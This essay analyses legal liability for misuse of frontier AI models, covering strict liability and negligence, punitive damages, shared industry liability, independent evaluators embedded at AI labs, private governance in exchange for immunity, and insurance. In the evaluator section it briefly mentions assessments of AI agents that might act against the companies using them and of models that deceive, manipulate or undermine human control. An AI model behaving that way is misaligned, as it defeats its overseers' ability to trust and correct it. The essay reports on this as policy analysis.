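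$800bn ÷ $5tn = 0.16

or 16% of the harm. The other 84% would fall on the victims.

Losing the whole company is a powerful threat, so a developer has more incentive to prevent such an attack than Ball concluded. In the earlier worked example, a developer bearing 16% of the loss would still spend $3m on safeguards. Spending $3m instead of $9m is a serious shortfall, and it would leave $25m of expected harm instead of $10m.

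The right percentage is uncertain. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75tn after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, and using that figure would raise the percentage to 35%. But most of that value would vanish after such an attack, and a court couldn't use it to pay victims. The $131bn that Anthropic had on hand is less than 3% of $5tn. Any doubt that the victims could prove their case would lower all of these percentages.

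Baker assumes that a company fails once it owes half its market value, or $400bn in Ball's example. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, society's expected loss is $500m, but the company counts only $40m of it. On Baker's assumptions about how well safeguards work, the company would spend $13.3m and leave about $109m of expected harm. (Baker gives $122m, which seems to include the spending.) Spending another $22m would have reduced the expected harm to less than $9m.

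Treating the ratio as a share works for safeguards that make an attack less likely, but it overstates the developer's incentive to adopt safeguards that make an attack smaller. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1tn choosing between a 1% risk of doing $1tn of damage and a 1% risk of doing $5tn. Either would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. A system that detected an attack early and limited the damage to $1tn instead of $5tn could save the public $4tn without saving the company any money.

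Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, because a developer that takes enough care can escape liability and survive. He gives the example of a company with $5bn in assets and a possible disaster costing $200bn. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
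|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive safeguards, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic ones. Under negligence, if a court accepts the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the developer buys them, because paying $50m and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60m. This supports Ramakrishnan. But if the court requires the comprehensive safeguards, the developer would rather buy the basic ones and risk bankruptcy than pay $200m to avoid liability, so the stricter standard leads to less safety.

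Ramakrishnan expected a negligence rule to encourage the comprehensive safeguards too, but by his numbers it does so only if the developer has more than $30bn to lose. The richest developers now have that much, so a $200bn disaster is less of a problem for them than for the company in his example. A start-up with a dangerous model and few assets is still hard to influence through damages under either rule.

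### Can the law collect the rest?

In the AXRP episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host, Daniel Filan, observed that if an AI destroyed the world, it would be too late to sue. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, and he has developed this idea in his academic work. If a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a much larger one, the court would also charge the developer for that larger risk.

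With Baker's odds of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss in Ball's example is $500m. A company worth $800bn counts only $80m of that, which leaves a gap of $420m. Suppose the same weak safeguard also has a 1 in 100 chance of letting through a smaller attack that costs a hospital $100m. To close the gap, the court in the hospital's case would have to add $42bn in punitive damages, since 1% of $42bn is $420m. The idea is attractive because Anthropic could pay this amount.

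But $42bn is 420 times the hospital's loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would need them even for risks that a developer took in good faith. Someone would also have to estimate the odds of the larger disaster, and if the true odds were 1 in 100,000, the award would be about ten times too high.

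Punitive damages would work best for cyberattacks, where small incidents are common and may reveal the weakness that a larger attack would exploit. They would help much less with biological weapons, because the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if a leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, its competitors would have to make up the difference. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, paying into state funds that cover claims when an insurer fails. Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

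The danger is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals had to pay. Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend everything it had before the others paid anything. He also points out that companies with limited assets already leave part of their risk to the public. Rivals are at least better placed than the public to notice recklessness and object to it.

His plan would help most with losses somewhat larger than one company can pay. Hurricane Katrina, which he uses as a benchmark, caused an estimated $125bn in damage, and Anthropic alone now has about that much on hand. But in Ball's example, $4.2tn in damages would remain unpaid after Anthropic had lost everything. If four rivals split that equally, each would owe more than $1tn, and the plan could bankrupt the whole industry without fully compensating the victims.

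The formula for dividing the bill is also a problem. Friedman wants riskier companies to owe more, but suggests measuring risk with figures such as computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a company's size. A large developer with excellent filters would owe as much as an equally large one with none, so improving its filters would not reduce its bill. American courts might also struggle to collect from a foreign developer of open-weight models, whose safeguards may be the weakest.

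Friedman acknowledges that his plan depends on courts first holding a developer liable. For misuse, that is the step most in doubt.

### When it is safer not to know

Even if courts could collect every dollar, liability could still make it cheaper for companies to do less safety testing, a problem that Ramakrishnan considers especially worrying for AI. If a company tests its product and finds a danger, victims can use the results to argue that it knew about the risk and went ahead anyway, which may also justify punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive for decades.

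Liability could discourage developers from checking their own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for eleven months. If a contractor had used those models to plan an attack, the company's own review would have been valuable evidence against it. A company that never checked would have had no such review to hand over. It could also have struggled to show that it had been careful, so liability gives developers some reason to check, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against investigating too thoroughly.

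With most products, outsiders can do much of the safety research. Ramakrishnan argues that AI is different because so much of the knowledge and expertise is inside the companies that build the models. Society relies on those companies to discover what the models can do and how to make them safer, so a legal rule that discourages this research could do more harm than it would in other industries. He therefore calls liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

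Strict liability would not remove the problem. The developer's carelessness would matter less, but evidence that its model caused the harm would matter even more. Juries would probably still award larger sums against a company that had known of the danger. Weil's punitive damages could worsen the problem, because each small incident a developer reported might bring a claim for a disaster that never happened.

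Lawsuits also reveal information. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google, and a trial could test that claim against internal documents. Suits against carmakers have helped trigger recalls. But this information emerges only after somebody has been hurt, and a company that expects to be sued can avoid writing such things down.

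A developer close to bankruptcy may behave even worse. Suppose it learns that its model has caused more harm than the company can pay for, but the trial is two years away. Releasing a riskier model might earn enough to save the company, and if that model causes another disaster, the owners have little left to lose. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection," a term borrowed from finance.

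He suggests several changes that only a legislature could make. A developer would pay extra damages on top of compensation if it had failed to look for a harm or disclose it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such experts or had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used. Comparing developers' safeguards would make it easier to decide what counts as reasonable care. But it could also discourage a developer from being the first to try a new safeguard, if rivals that would then have to copy it pressed the developer not to use it.

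These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and he wants government officials or independent firms to have the power to check that they have done so before anyone is harmed.

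## Can outside evaluators and insurers correct the incentives?

An outside inspector can check a developer's safeguards before anyone is harmed, but this will help only if he has a reason to be strict. He loses nothing from a weak filter unless he relies on it himself or has to pay when it fails. Anderson's 2001 paper describes how governments had this problem with official tests of computer security.

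### Who pays the inspector?

Under a standard known as the Orange Book, the US government evaluated security products that it would rely on itself, so any flaw its evaluators missed put its own secrets at risk. ITSEC, the European equivalent, made the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the later Common Criteria kept that rule. Vendors could then shop around for the commercial laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest.

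The people who designed these schemes foresaw the danger and licensed the laboratories, so that the threat of losing a licence would deter them from cutting corners. But Anderson thought the lack of real sanctions was probably one reason the schemes failed. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations, and the system hadn't worked well in any of them. The laboratories mostly gave vendors what they wanted, even when this was bad for the product's users. Experts tend to be called in after something has gone wrong, so his cases don't show how often evaluations failed.

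Anderson also thought a certificate could hurt the person it was meant to protect. Suppose someone forges a woman's digital signature on a contract and tries to hold her to it. If nobody has evaluated the signing product, she can ask the court to order its full documentation released so that her expert can look for flaws, but the court may be much less willing to do this if the product has a certificate. Similarly, an AI developer sued over a weak safeguard could show the jury a favourable report from an evaluator it had chosen.

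Certificates can also attract dubious companies, which need them more than reputable ones do. Anderson and Moore cited a study by Benjamin Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Buyers who can't judge quality for themselves, like the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model, may be worse off if they trust a certificate.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

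In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, roughly the access its own risk staff have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

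METR's funding arrangement is much better than that of the Common Criteria. METR relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. It has also published criticism of Anthropic, finding in May that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise its report.

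Anthropic still chose its own inspector. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that METR is not a meaningful check. He points to METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The May review is evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss those examiners. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company needs access to do its work, and could lose that access by offending the company.

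The first big report also showed that a company can hide much of the evidence even when it can't veto the conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. When a British House of Commons committee asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

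OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he liked the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

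By early December Apollo, one of the four evaluators, was complaining that OpenAI had limited its access. Apollo had expected to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on a right to describe the limits on its work. An evaluator without that right could publish a mild report, and readers would not know how little it had seen.

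In the third and newest arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The agreement follows from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The arrangement covers more developers than the other two, including SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok. But a company that hires its own auditor is in the same position as a vendor under the Common Criteria. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls also aren't due until a month after the hiring deadline.

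### Do they check safeguards against misuse?

Most of this inspection concerns a danger other than misuse. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Its October assessment at Anthropic covered how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covered AI agents that might act against the companies using them.

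OpenAI says its programme covers safeguards and monitoring as well as alignment, so some of it may be relevant to misuse. But the four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern models that try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither plan includes checking whether a criminal can get past a filter.

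One of Anthropic's evaluators, SecureBio, has a more relevant background, since it is a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it along with the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

Government institutes have done more on misuse. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes tested a new version of Claude before its release, including its safeguards and its abilities in biology and hacking (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute has continued this work, and its measurements of how long it takes to defeat safeguards are still among the best public evidence on how developers compare. A government institute is also closer to the Orange Book arrangement, because it works for the public that would suffer from an attack and is not paid by the developer.

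Pre-release testing would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. An inspector with a company laptop could have found this in an afternoon, if the job had included checking the filters. But most people who test safeguards work from outside the company, and the evaluators with the best access are mostly looking for other things.

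The risk of misuse also makes evaluations harder to publish. A detailed account of how to defeat a filter would help attackers, so the developer has a good reason to remove it from the published version. Readers must then rely even more on the evaluator's independence.

All these arrangements are voluntary, and they don't cover the developers with the weakest safeguards. None of the six companies that promised to hire auditors is Chinese, so China's Z.ai can keep publishing models without an auditor.

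### Inspection in exchange for immunity

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to give developers a stronger reason to accept inspection. Governments would authorise several private bodies to set and check standards for AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but if a developer joined and met the body's standard, which would demand more than ordinary care, victims could no longer sue it in tort for what its users did with its models.

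Unlike most of the 2026 arrangements, this one is mainly about misuse. Ball wanted it to address property loss through fraud and hacking as well as physical harm. He listed monitoring users and resisting attempts to defeat safeguards among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. The private body would examine the whole company and all its models, so a developer couldn't satisfy it by protecting only its most powerful model.

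Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If a criminal defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. The power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Almost everything people do requires intelligence, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should pay for everything the drinkers do.

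The analogy works well for a developer that publishes a general model and never sees it again. It is weaker for a hosted model because the host, unlike a power company, receives a written request before each crime and can refuse it. Ball's phone example also depends on the country, since phone companies in Singapore sometimes have to refund victims of fraudulent messages.

Ball also had practical objections to lawsuits. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if somebody else was more to blame. He gave the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. If a firm using Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest American target. Lawsuits are also slow and unpredictable, and Ball feared that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their race with China. Only about half the money from tort cases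 reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

The comparison with vaccines is partly an argument against immunity. The vaccine scheme made vaccines viable to sell by replacing lawsuits with another way of paying the injured. A law that stopped victims of misuse from suing, without creating a fund to pay them, would save legal fees but leave the victims with nothing from the developer.

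Ball also thought that any liability system would in practice mean strict liability for open-weight models, because a court could always find that keeping the model closed would have been safer. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, feared that liability would encourage developers to publish their weights. Both effects are plausible, and no court case has yet shown which is stronger.

### What would keep the private bodies strict?

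Ball wanted the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance, and hoped this would reveal which methods work best. But Anderson blamed the failures of the Common Criteria on evaluators competing for paying vendors. Ball's plan includes protections against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the bodies it authorised. The commercial laboratories that did Common Criteria evaluations also needed a licence, so the outcome would depend on whether the government was willing to revoke a body's authorisation.

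Revoking a body's authority would be a strong threat if every developer it had approved then lost its legal protection, and developers would have a reason to avoid a lax body. But the government might hesitate if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

The bodies could also demand only so much, because joining is voluntary. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $4m a year. It would accept a standard that added $3m a year to its costs, but probably not one that added $10m, unless approval also brought in customers. Immunity is worth little if courts rarely make developers pay for misuse. The scheme would therefore work best where liability was already a serious threat, which is the situation Ball wanted to avoid.

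Once a developer had immunity, neither it nor the private body would owe the victim anything for a user's crime. A body would have more reason to examine a safeguard closely if it had to pay part of the loss when one it had approved failed, as an insurer already does.

### How insurance could put a price on safeguards

Anderson mentioned another kind of evaluation, in which insurers' laboratories test equipment. The testers work for the companies that will pay if the equipment fails, much as the Orange Book's evaluators worked for the government that would use the systems they evaluated.

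Anderson and Moore say that an insurer looks at a firm's computer systems and how the firm manages them before setting a premium. The insurer may suggest improvements, and over the years it learns from claims data which precautions work. Suppose a voice-cloning service only asks users to tick a box to confirm consent, and its expected claims are $2m a year. If requiring a recorded statement of consent would reduce those claims to $500,000, an insurer that knows this can offer a discount of up to $1.5m for making the change.

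The service would save money on claims by adding the check even without insurance. But it may not know how much the check helps, while an insurer with fifty such customers can compare them. Paying a premium also means paying this year for the risk of a later disaster, which makes it harder for a manager to weaken a filter and leave before the consequences appear. If the law required insurance, even a start-up too poor to pay damages would have to pay a premium that reflected some of the harm it could cause.

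Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insurer can't watch everything the customer does. A developer could loosen its filters after passing the insurer's inspection. Insurers usually respond by making the customer bear part of each loss, and they could also require evidence that the filters are still running.

The larger limit is that liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes. If a defrauded mother has no claim against the company whose software cloned her daughter's voice, the insurer loses nothing from the fraud and has no reason to ask about consent. Ball's proposed immunity would have the same effect by removing the developer's liability for users' crimes, and with it the insurer's interest in preventing them.

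### When every policyholder claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $10m loss in any year. On average, ten companies claim each year, which costs the insurer $100m. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will occur less than once every 500 years on average, so $200m is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

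Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single way round its safeguards would harm all of them at once. The average cost is still $100m a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance each year of a $10bn bill. If keeping money available costs the insurer 5% a year, that adds $10m to its annual costs in the first case and $500m in the second. To break even, it must charge each company about $110,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second, even though the expected loss is the same. Many companies would not buy insurance at the higher price.

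Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria used this kind of problem to explain why insurance against cyberattacks was still little used in 2006. In Anderson and Moore's summary, Böhme and Kataria pointed out that a failure at one firm can undo the precautions of another firm connected to it, and that one attack can exploit a flaw in software that many firms share. Insurers were especially wary of global attacks, such as computer worms. Anderson and Moore also cited research finding that correlated risk led firms to spend too little on both insurance and security, and they doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance at all if the law had made it pay for the failures of its software.

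A leading AI developer is in much the same position as Microsoft was. Thousands of deployers may depend on one model, so an insurer that covers them can't reduce its risk by signing up more of them. Voice fraud is easier to insure, because it usually consists of many separate thefts of moderate size. A biological attack is the hardest case, because insurers have no past claims to base a price on.

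Ball pointed to the 1980s as a warning, when American courts had made liability broader and less predictable. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care centres and local governments, couldn't afford insurance or couldn't get it at any price. Insurers can price a high risk more easily than an unknown one, so liability under a new law on AI misuse would be easier to insure if the law set clear limits on what developers owed.

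### What insurers have done so far

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims related to AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adopts one, a deployer may have to pay for harm to third parties that its ordinary liability policy might otherwise have covered.

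An executive at the insurance broker Aon gave the newspaper the same explanation as Böhme and Kataria. He thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy, developed with the start-up Armilla, for businesses that are sued because an AI tool performs badly. It can pay for harm to third parties, but only if the tool performs worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. A model that writes a convincing phishing email for a criminal has not become any worse, so such a policy would do little for the victim.

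The insurance available to developers also looks small beside the largest risks. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300m would pay for only 0.006% of the losses from the $5tn cyberattack in Ball's example.
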